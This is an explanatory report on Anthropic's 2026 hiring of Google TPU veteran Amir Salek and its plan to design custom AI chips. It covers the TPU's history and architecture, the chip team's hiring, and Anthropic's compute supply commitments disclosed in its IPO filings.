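# Anthropic's hiring of Google chip veteran Amir Salek and its plan to design its own AI chips

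## What Anthropic announced

On Friday 21 August 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, said that Amir Salek was joining its compute team. Salek ran Google's AI chip business until 2022. Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Anthropic gets its compute from chips that other companies design, mainly Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Sixteen days before announcing the hire, it confirmed that it was building a team to design its own chips.

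According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*, Salek joins the compute team and reports to James Bradbury. Bloomberg linked the hire to the chip project, writing that Anthropic was laying the groundwork for its own semiconductors, but did not give Salek's title or list his duties.

Bradbury is Anthropic's head of compute, according to Benzinga's *Google's Chip Veteran Just Joined Anthropic* (2026). Bradbury already held that title in November 2025, when Google put its seventh-generation AI chip on general sale and quoted Bradbury as a customer. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) carried the quotation and Google's statement that Anthropic planned to use up to a million of the chips. Salek therefore reports to the executive who has spoken publicly for Anthropic as a buyer of the product line Salek used to run.

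Anthropic described the compute team's work in a job advertisement, *Capacity Engineer, Compute*. The team works out how much processing capacity the company needs and how to use it well. It contributes to cloud infrastructure strategy, advises on decisions that affect the budget, and provides capacity planning and performance expertise to finance and engineering leaders. The description of the team's mission does not include chip design. However, the advertisement is for an "early member" of the team, so it probably predates the chip project, and the team's remit may have widened since. Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo, joined the team in July 2026 and spoke of working there with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, according to *Anthropic recruits Monzo cofounder Tom Blomfield for AI compute team* (Coulter, 2026).

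### The chips in question

A model such as Claude consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer combines those weights with the user's text, almost entirely through multiplication and addition. An ordinary central processor can do this arithmetic, but it is built for flexibility and performs relatively few operations at once. An accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic much faster because it has many arithmetic units working in parallel.

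The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images on screens, which, like AI, takes a lot of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia and AMD sell them as general-purpose accelerators to any buyer. Google designed its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit, or TPU, for AI arithmetic from the start. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium.

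A custom chip, also called an ASIC, XPU or custom silicon, is an accelerator designed for a company's own workload. The company may still let others use it. TPUs are custom chips for Google, and Trainium chips are custom chips for Amazon, but Anthropic uses both as a customer and has never had an accelerator designed solely for Claude.

AI companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights. The model makes predictions about examples, software measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times across thousands of linked chips. Inference runs the trained model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips produce an answer piece by piece while someone waits for it. An answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the cost recurs with every request.

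Most accelerators do both training and inference, but designers who know which matters more can make different choices, as Google has begun to do. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* describes an eighth TPU generation with one chip for training, which Broadcom helps to design, and another for inference, which Google is working on with MediaTek. An outsider would therefore want to know early on which job a custom chip is for.

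The same Google programme is an example of how the industry divides the work. Google decides what its chips should do, and its design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, turn that specification into a design ready for the factory. Google plans to have TSMC manufacture both chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the largest foundry, a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia and AMD don't own leading-edge factories either. Amazon has turned to TSMC, Marvell and Intel for its data-centre chips, and Microsoft has turned to Broadcom, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). When the press writes that an AI company is "making" its own chip, it nearly always means that the company is designing the chip and paying another company to manufacture it.

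### The project from April to November

Reuters was the first to report the project, on 10 April 2026. *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said that Anthropic was exploring the idea. The plans were at an early stage, and the company might still decide only to buy chips. One of the three said that Anthropic had not committed to a specific design or assembled a dedicated team. A spokesperson declined to comment.

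Reuters gave a shortage of AI chips and Anthropic's very fast growth as background to the idea. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A chip it had not yet designed could not ease the shortage in 2026, and the company was still buying large amounts of computing capacity from others. Four days before the Reuters story, Anthropic (2026) had announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw), which it expected to start coming online in 2027.

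By the summer, Anthropic was in talks with Samsung, which runs a foundry business, according to The Information (*Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*). SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) dates that report to early June, but the site's earlier story on the talks is dated 2 July, and other coverage also places the report in July.

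Anthropic first publicly acknowledged the project on Wednesday 5 August, when a spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was building an in-house silicon team to design custom chips for Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* quotes parts of the statement, in which Anthropic said it would co-design its hardware and models so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need". The company also said it would continue its "multi-chip approach", and that hardware from Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central to its growth.

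Co-design means choosing a chip's features and those of the models it will run so that they suit each other. SiliconANGLE gives memory as an example. An off-the-shelf accelerator may have slightly more memory than a model needs, so the buyer has paid for memory that sits idle, or slightly less, so the model runs less well. A company that designs both can adjust either one to fix the mismatch. Anthropic's statement committed it to co-design but did not specify any features of the chip or the models.

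The remark about a multi-chip approach is consistent with Anthropic's earlier statements. In October 2025, in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, Anthropic described its compute strategy as a "diversified approach" built on three chip platforms. By August 2026 it was naming four suppliers. By this account, its own chip would be one more source of compute alongside the others. Anthropic would still depend on a foundry to make the chip and on other companies to supply the memory, so The Next Web overstates Anthropic's independence when it calls the chip a fifth option that the company "controls entirely".

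Anthropic had posted a job listing for engineers to join a "custom silicon team". It asked for experience in chip design and verification, which means checking that a design meets its specification before it is manufactured. The salary range was $320,000 to $485,000. Applicants had to show that they had been directly involved in finishing and shipping a chip, and to be comfortable "making consequential calls without a large organization behind them". These requirements suggest a small team of veterans. Salek, hired sixteen days later, fits that description, though he is clearly much more senior than the engineers the listing sought.

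On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. On 3 November, The Information published *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. The chip team had 15 people and was using Claude in its engineering work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Seven months earlier, the project had no dedicated team. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no news of a finished design, a signed manufacturer or a delivery date.

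These reports are not equally reliable. Anthropic made public statements on 5 and 21 August. The April and July stories rely on unnamed sources, although the August confirmation supported the substance of the April story. The November figure comes from what Anthropic told prospective investors, to whom it had reason to present the project favourably.

### What Anthropic left out

Salek's title is not given, so it is unclear whether Salek leads the chip team. Some outlets say so, and they may be right, since Anthropic is recruiting chip designers and presumably wants a founder of Google's chip programme to work on chips. But Bloomberg's report supports only the team and the reporting line. Benzinga says Salek will support the development of compute infrastructure, which could also include data centres and bought hardware. EconoTimes' summary of the November report does not mention Salek, so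 the size of the chip team does not indicate who runs it.

Anthropic did not give a budget in either August announcement. Reuters, citing industry sources, estimated that designing any advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, a figure that recurs in the coverage. The estimate covers skilled engineers' pay and the work of making sure that manufacturing produces no defects.

Anthropic also has not said what the chip is for, though some coverage treats its purpose as known, as in the headline of Martindale (2026), *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. SiliconANGLE calls an inference chip likely, because OpenAI's recent custom chip is for inference and inference is often an AI provider's biggest infrastructure expense. Anthropic's reference to the scale its customers need also suggests an inference chip, since customers use Claude through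 inference.

Anthropic's accounts complicate the second of those reasons. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of this, or below about $3 billion, went on serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. This does not rule out an inference chip, because research also uses a good deal of inference. Developers have their models generate large amounts of output to test them and train them further. The customers' share may also grow. The size of the compute bill is therefore not enough to determine the chip's purpose.

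Anthropic has not said who will manufacture the chip. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages* reports that the August statement gave no timeline and that the company did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself. It is very unlikely to, since few companies in the world can make advanced chips. Samsung is the only candidate the press has named, and The Information reported talks with it, not a contract.

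## Salek's record at Google and the team around him

Amir Salek has spent most of his career running teams that design chips. According to Cerberus (2022), the private equity firm that hired him after Google, he holds a doctorate from the University of Southern California and founded and led Nvidia's system-on-a-chip design group. A system-on-a-chip combines most of a computer's parts, such as the processor, graphics and memory controller, on one piece of silicon, as in a phone. Salek was also chip lead at PMC-Sierra, which made communications chips, according to Benzinga.

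Salek moved to Google in 2013, according to an unsigned online biography, *Amir Salek*. It cites a March 2022 LinkedIn post in which he wrote about leaving after eight and a half years, so he probably started around September 2013. He became head of silicon for Google's technical infrastructure and for Google Cloud, which rents computing to outside customers. The biography lists chips for video, images and security among his responsibilities, along with the TPU.

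In March 2022 Salek joined Cerberus as a senior managing director and a partner in Tracker Ventures, its new venture capital arm, which planned to invest in semiconductors, AI and other technologies. A later Cerberus profile, *Amir Salek*, lists him on a team that invests in supply chains. He had therefore been an investor for nearly four and a half years when Anthropic hired him, and his reputation as a chip executive rests mainly on the TPU.

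### Why Google wanted its own chip

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU in detail, and Salek is one of its 76 authors. Google had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006, but few applications could use it, and those few could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013, however, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would require it to double its data centres, which would have been very expensive with ordinary processors.

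Google bought GPUs for training and began developing a custom chip for inference that it wanted to be ten times as cost-effective as a GPU. The team first tried FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but dropped them because GPUs performed better. It then designed, verified, built and deployed the custom chip, the TPU, in just 15 months. The TPU was in Google's data centres in 2015, so those 15 months can't have begun much before October 2013, about when Salek arrived.

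To meet the deadline, the team put the TPU on a card that fitted into a disk slot in an existing server, and had the server send it instructions so it didn't have to fetch its own. They also left out several features, including most of the circuitry for saving energy when the chip was not busy. At a tenth of its full load, a TPU still drew 88% of its full power.

### How the grid works

Each layer of a neural network mostly computes weighted sums. It multiplies every input by a weight and adds the products to get one output, then does the same with different weights for the next. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs 65,536 multiplications. An ordinary processor uses little of its energy for this arithmetic and most of it for handling instructions and moving numbers in and out of memory, as Jouppi (2025) explained in *Architectures for the AI Era*.

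The TPU avoids most of that movement with a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays for the whole calculation. Inputs then enter from the left edge, one to each row. At each tick of the chip's clock, a cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the product to a running sum from the cell above. It passes the new sum to the cell below and the input to the cell on its right. The number that leaves the bottom of a column is a finished weighted sum.

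In a column of two cells, for example, the upper cell might hold the weight 3 and the lower cell the weight 1, with inputs of 2 and 5. At the first tick, the upper cell computes 2 × 3 = 6 and sends the 6 down. At the second tick, the lower cell receives the 5, computes 5 × 1 = 5, adds the 6 and sends out 11. The 5 has to enter one tick after the 2 so that it reaches the lower cell at the same time as the 6. In the full grid, each row starts one tick after the row above it, so the calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave.

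Each input crosses a whole row, so the chip reads it from memory once and uses it 256 times. This arrangement, called a systolic array after the pumping of the heart, dates from the 1970s. Jouppi says the TPU's grid reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold.

Each of the grid's 65,536 cells does a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, giving the chip a peak speed of about 92 trillion operations a second. The cells can be small because they work with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit multiplication with decimals. The chip also has 24 mebibytes of memory for intermediate results, so one layer's outputs can become the next layer's inputs without leaving the chip.

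### What Google measured

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in the same data centres in 2015. They ran six of Google's applications, which made up 95% of its neural network inference work. The table shows how many times better the TPU did.

| Measure | Against the Intel CPU | Against the Nvidia GPU |
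|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, six applications counted equally | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Speed per chip, weighted by actual use | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Work per watt, whole server | 17 to 34 | 14 to 16 |
| Work per watt, without the host server's power | 41 to 83 | 25 to 29 |

The speedups varied widely around the averages. An image-type network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the Intel processor, but another network, of a kind then common for speech and translation, ran only 1.2 times as fast, which was no faster than on the GPU. Memory speed limited this second network. Its weights were stored in chips outside the TPU that delivered 34 gigabytes a second. An application had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of weights it fetched to keep the whole grid busy, and this network did only 96. As a result, it reached 2.8 trillion operations a second out of a possible 92 trillion.

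Response time explains part of the TPU's advantage. CPUs and GPUs work most efficiently when they process many requests together, but then each request has to wait. The developers of one application wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit the GPU ran at 37% of its top speed and the TPU at 80%.

Google was testing its own chip, and some choices favoured it. The widely quoted claim of 30 to 80 times more work per watt excludes the power used by the host server. The Intel processor ran the applications with more precise, slower arithmetic. Google had tried 8-bit arithmetic on it for only one application, which ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six applications had gained as much, the TPU's best advantage over the Intel processor would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Nvidia also released the P40, a GPU much faster at 8-bit work, after Google deployed the TPU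 but before the paper appeared.

Even so, the chip seems to have met its target. Google did not publish prices and used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. The TPU was at least 14 times better than the GPU Google could buy, by the stricter whole-server figure. The team also calculated that the K80's memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast, and said it might have designed such a version if it had had more than 15 months.

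Google found more uses for the chip than it had expected. It thought it might build fewer than 10,000 but ended up building more than 100,000, for advertising, search, speech and other work, according to Andy Swing, an engineer on the programme quoted by Google Cloud.

### From one chip to pods of thousands

The second TPU, which Google announced in 2017, could also train models. Training adjusts weights by tiny amounts, so it needs a much wider range of values than 8-bit whole numbers allow. Norrie and Patil (2020), two of the programme's engineers, described the solution, a 16-bit format called bfloat16. It covers about the same range as the usual 32-bit format but with fewer significant digits. The engineers also shrank the grid to 128 by 128 cells. For the same total number of cells, four grids of that size kept their cells 1.6 times as busy as one large grid, and sixteen smaller grids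 would have raised that only to 1.7.

Google introduced liquid cooling with the third generation in 2018 because the chips gave off more heat. It had also begun to link TPUs into pods, groups of chips with fast direct connections that can work on one model together. The fourth generation, which Google announced in 2021, had 4,096 chips in a pod and was the newest when Salek left.

The seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, does 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second per chip and has up to 9,216 chips in a pod, according to daily.dev's *Google launches Ironwood TPU and previews eighth gen split*. Each chip's peak speed is 50 times that of the first TPU. The chips in a pod share 1.77 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, stacked memory beside the accelerator, according to Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*. The first TPU had 8 gibibytes of ordinary memory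 for its weights.

In late 2026, Google's TPU line is in its eighth generation, which has four systems. Google introduced the 8t for training and the 8i for inference in April. The 8t comes in pods of 9,600 chips and has nearly three times Ironwood's computing performance, according to daily.dev's *Google new TPU generation is specifically designed for agents*. On 9 November, Google added the 8i Max and the 8tx. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory of the 8i, for models that process very long documents or conversations at once. The 8tx runs models on confidential data in a protected part of the hardware.

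The first TPU was for Google's own use. Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs have nearly 100 customers and that customers can now install the chips in their own data centres.

### Did Salek deliver seven generations?

Bloomberg wrote that Salek "delivered the first seven generations" of Google's TPUs, which does not match Google's public numbering. Google had announced four generations by the time Salek left in March 2022. It announced the fifth in 2023, the sixth in 2024, and the seventh in 2025.

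The claim may well come from Salek himself. Benzinga found it in his LinkedIn profile, which credits him with seven generations of "TPU solutions" for Google's data centres. Outlook Business, working from the Bloomberg report, wrote more cautiously that he "was involved in delivering" them. Repetition of the figure across articles is therefore not evidence that it is right.

Salek might be counting variants as separate "solutions". Google made an inference version of the fourth-generation chip, the v4i, so by 2022 it had five TPU designs for data centres. It also made the Edge TPU, a small version for devices, but that did not go into data centres. Salek might also be counting chips that were still in development when he left. Chips take years to design, so work had almost certainly begun on the two fifth-generation chips that Google released in 2023, the v5e and v5p, which would bring the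 total to seven. This is a guess, though, and "delivered" would be an odd word for unfinished chips. Neither Salek nor Google seems to have explained the count, so it can't be reconciled with the public record.

Salek was Google's head of silicon while the company put four generations of TPUs into service, and his group probably did early work on the fifth. *Amir Salek* credits him with the same four generations.

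Others have a better claim than Salek to the TPU's design. The biography quotes a Financial Times podcast that called him "the brains behind Google's TPU chip", but according to Jouppi and colleagues, Norman Jouppi was the project's senior architect, and Luiz Barroso and James Laudon helped start it. All the paper's authors except David Patterson, who arrived in 2016, worked on the chip. Salek's name appears in the alphabetical part of the author list, and the paper does not describe his role. His title suggests that he built and ran the organisation that turned the architects' ideas into working chips. Amin Vahdat's team is now responsible for Google's custom silicon, data centres and networks, according to Google's *Amin Vahdat*.

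### What Salek can bring to Anthropic

Salek's experience starting chip groups from nothing is probably the most useful part of his record for Anthropic. He did it at Nvidia and again at Google, where the TPU was the first custom chip to reach production, if the online biography is right. Anthropic is at that stage now. It wrote "There is no process to inherit" in its advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, who would run the chip project's schedule.

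Salek has also designed for a customer inside his own company. The TPU team knew which six applications made up most of its workload and could ask their developers what they needed. Those needs could still change. One group of developers told the team in 2014 that they could accept a response time of 10 milliseconds, then cut the limit to 7 when they moved their application to the TPU. Anthropic's chip team has an even narrower job, since it only has to serve Claude, and its colleagues decide what the next Claude will look like.

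He should also be used to working with outside companies. The same advertisement describes the project as "partner-heavy by design". The manager would deal with design firms, a foundry, companies that license ready-made circuits, and companies that package and test finished chips. Google divides the work in a similar way, and press reports have named Broadcom as its partner on TPUs from Salek's time. He has probably already had to decide which work to give to a partner and which to keep in-house.

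The first TPU's 15-month schedule is a poor guide to Anthropic's, however. That chip did only inference, used ordinary memory and did not need to exchange data with other TPUs. The largest of the six networks it ran had 100 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. A chip for Claude will almost certainly need high-bandwidth memory and fast links to many other chips, which will make it harder to design.

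Salek can't bring Google's size or software with him. Google could spread the cost of the TPU over search, advertising, speech recognition and later its cloud customers, whereas Anthropic has one family of models to cover the cost of its chip. A chip also needs a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the hardware, and a good deal of other code. Google was still improving that code long after the first TPU was in service. Its programs filled the chip's entire 24-mebibyte buffer for 18 months, until better memory allocation cut the most any program needed to 14 mebibytes.

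Much of this software remains private. The parts that Google had not released as open source include the TPU compiler, the runtime (the code that manages a program while it runs) and the code for linking several pods, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7*. Anthropic will have to write its own equivalents or get them from a partner. Its engineers have relevant experience because they already adapt Claude to several companies' accelerators, and Anthropic's job advertisements say that the chip team will work with these engineers.

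Salek has also been away from Google for more than four years. He left eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and serving large language models to the public has since become a main use of accelerators. Since he left, Google has released four more generations of TPUs and begun making separate chips for training and inference. Salek kept in touch with the industry at Cerberus, where his work included investing in semiconductors. But he is probably more up to date on how to run a chip project than on the details of current designs, and Anthropic needs other people for those.

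### The people around him

Clive Chan joined Anthropic before Salek did, announcing on 6 June 2026 that he had left OpenAI. He had been at OpenAI for about 2.4 years and was the second person it hired for its custom chip, according to Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan joins Anthropic after helping build custom AI chip program* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* quotes him as saying of his old colleagues, "I don't think there's a better chip design team anywhere".

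Before OpenAI, Chan spent two and a half years at Tesla, where he worked on software and number formats for Dojo, the carmaker's custom system for training AI models, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla machine learning engineer Clive Chan joins OpenAI*. Salek has run a large chip organisation at a rich, established company. Chan complements him because he recently helped an AI developer design its first chip with a partner, which is much closer to Anthropic's position. The Next Web reasonably took Chan's hiring as a sign that Anthropic had moved from exploring the idea of a chip to developing one, and Anthropic confirmed the project two months later.

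In August, Anthropic (2026) advertised for engineers who have "shipped silicon". In practice, this means they have worked on a chip that went through tape-out, when the finished design goes to the foundry, and then reached customers. A mistake found after tape-out can delay a chip by months, so a small team has good reason to want people who have been through it before.

The advertisement covers eight specialities, including chip logic, physical layout, testing, packaging and working with the foundry. Anthropic wants applicants who know at least one in depth and have a working knowledge of related ones, because each person will cover "a large surface". Typical tasks include writing the specification for the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, regularly delivering versions of the design to a partner, and finding the fault if the first chips from the factory do not work. Applicants must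 also have used AI coding tools in their own work.

The programme manager's job pays $365,000 to $435,000, within the range for the engineers. Applicants need at least eight years of experience and must have taken one chip all the way to production, and Anthropic wants to hear where the schedule slipped. The manager's advertisement says that Anthropic has "decided to take design authority" over the hardware, while the engineers' advertisement leaves them to decide where to take that authority and where to rely on partners. This probably means that Anthropic will make the main decisions about the chip and leave some of its parts to others.

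Anthropic has also been hiring Google staff for its data centres, including Google's head of data centre design, according to Udinmwen's *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* (2026).

In November, EconoTimes counted 15 people on the chip team, about two for each speciality in the job advertisement for engineers. The TPU paper lists 75 people who worked on Google's first chip, which was far simpler than anything Anthropic is likely to need. The comparison is rough, because the paper's list includes software engineers and Anthropic's partners will supply some of the people for its chip. But unless the team grows a great deal, those partners will have to do much of the engineering.

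## The chips Anthropic buys and rents now

Anthropic's own chip would add to the very large supply the company has already ordered from others. In the 10 November 2026 amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute and related infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Designing an advanced chip costs less than a thousandth of the $900.9 billion, by the industry estimate that Reuters reported.

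Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq two days later. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. By then the underwriters had used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total sold to 1.127 billion at $83 each. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, still found roughly $900 billion of commitments in the final prospectus.

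### Supplier by supplier

The dollar amounts in the table come from two contract-by-contract accounts of the prospectus, Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). The power figures for Amazon and Broadcom come from *Meet the father of Claude*, an article on the investor site inter.capital that predates the prospectus. The AMD figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

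| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Dates | Does Anthropic pay for unused capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes, it pays any shortfall |
| Google and others | TPUs | $125bn to $150bn (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and deployment |
| Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 | Quarterly rent under a lease |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0bn, up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes, it pays any shortfall |
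| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes, unless Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, but either side can leave from early 2027 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Up to 2 GW | Announced July 2026 | Unclear |

Some of these rows may overlap, since the TPUs that Broadcom supplies could count towards the order for 2028 to 2031.

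The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require Anthropic to spend minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". For example, if Anthropic had used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would owe Google about $21 billion more, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This may matter because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

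These minimums leave little room for Anthropic's own chip to replace the ones it buys. Spread evenly over the contracts, they come to about $34 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic. Anthropic's total compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. If the company stopped growing, the three clouds alone would take most of its present compute budget until 2033, and any work it moved to its own chip would idle capacity it had already paid for. The chip therefore makes sense mainly for serving growth beyond the minimums.

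Anthropic gets TPUs in two ways. It rents some through Google's cloud and leases others from Broadcom, Google's design partner. Under an agreement of 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly rent, and Anthropic receives no cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of deferred rent grows to about $1.09 billion in a year.

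Before the prospectus came out, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were also arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic blacked out the price per TPU pod in the published Broadcom lease, so it is hard for outsiders to work out how cheap Anthropic's own chip would have to be to compete.

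Anthropic's large TPU order covers 2028 to 2031, when a chip it began in 2026 would probably first come into use. Anthropic has therefore already arranged a large supply of the most obvious alternative to its own chip. The final payment depends on price, how much capacity the suppliers deliver and how Anthropic deploys that capacity.

Anthropic gets some of its Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centres. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Further deals followed up to October, and the monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The initial periods of the two agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore not bound to spend the full $120.5 billion, but it could also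 lose the capacity at short notice.

That flexibility seems to be expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending was a main cause of the quarter's loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The similar amounts suggest that most of the short-term compute came from SpaceX, though neither company has confirmed it.

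Anthropic's smaller suppliers include Lambda and Nscale, two cloud companies that specialise in AI, and Akamai, an internet infrastructure company with a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. Anthropic has also reportedly placed a first order with Fractile, a British start-up that designs inference chips. The table omits this order because its value and terms are unclear.

### Why the totals differ

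The October version of the prospectus left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, so journalists calculated their own totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of deals with various providers to the TPU order of $125 billion to $150 billion, which gave the often-quoted range of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases included.

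Kahn's article also gives a total of $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. This adds the three cloud companies' minimums at the time to the most Anthropic could pay SpaceX, so it combines money Anthropic owes in any case with money it can avoid by cancelling.

On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion, which covers purchases and leases it had signed by 30 September and others it signed later. That version also raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. On 10 November, Anthropic raised the $895.4 billion figure to $900.9 billion.

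The totals differ partly because Anthropic was signing contracts so quickly. Its purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion more. These categories overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases not yet started came to about $105 billion at most on 31 December 2025, so Forlini must be wrong to give that date for the $417 billion.

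The newest total could still fall. In the 2 November version, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from arrangements that a party could terminate or that still depended on something else, such as a supplier's ability to raise money or get permits. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. That leaves about $682 billion on firmer terms. Anthropic also left the TPU order for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations, and it is unclear whether the overall total includes it.

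### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. The model's weights are essentially the same on all of them, but each kind of chip needs its own version of the program that does the arithmetic.

Engineers describe the model as a sequence of operations, and a compiler translates that sequence for one kind of chip. For the most demanding operations, engineers often write short programs called kernels by hand, because a good kernel keeps more of the chip busy. They can't just move a kernel from a TPU to a GPU or back, because a TPU kernel has to feed data to a large grid of cells, while a GPU kernel has to spread the work over many smaller processors.

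They also have to divide the model among chips. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the weights alone would need at least six chips. With 288 gigabytes per chip, they would need at least four. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the best way to divide the work depends on which chips are linked and how fast those links are.

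Finally, the engineers check that Claude behaves the same way on every type of chip. Chips and compilers round numbers differently, and small differences can change which piece of text the model produces next. In September 2025 Anthropic described such a fault in its TPU software. Parts of one calculation ran at different levels of precision and gave different results for which piece of text was most probable, so the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic's attempt to fix this exposed a second fault, in the compiler, that made some of Claude's answers worse.

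On top of these separate versions, Anthropic runs software it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". According to Forlini, it decides which work to run on which chips across the different cloud providers. For instance, it might send a customer's question to fast chips and a less urgent research job to the cheapest ones. Anthropic said the layer lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier, and that it took "years of significant investment to build".

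The layer would help Anthropic introduce its own chip. Anthropic could give the chip only the tasks it does well, compare its cost with that of the other chips, and send the work elsewhere if the chip failed. A company that uses only one type of accelerator would have to move everything to a new chip or run two systems at once for the first time.

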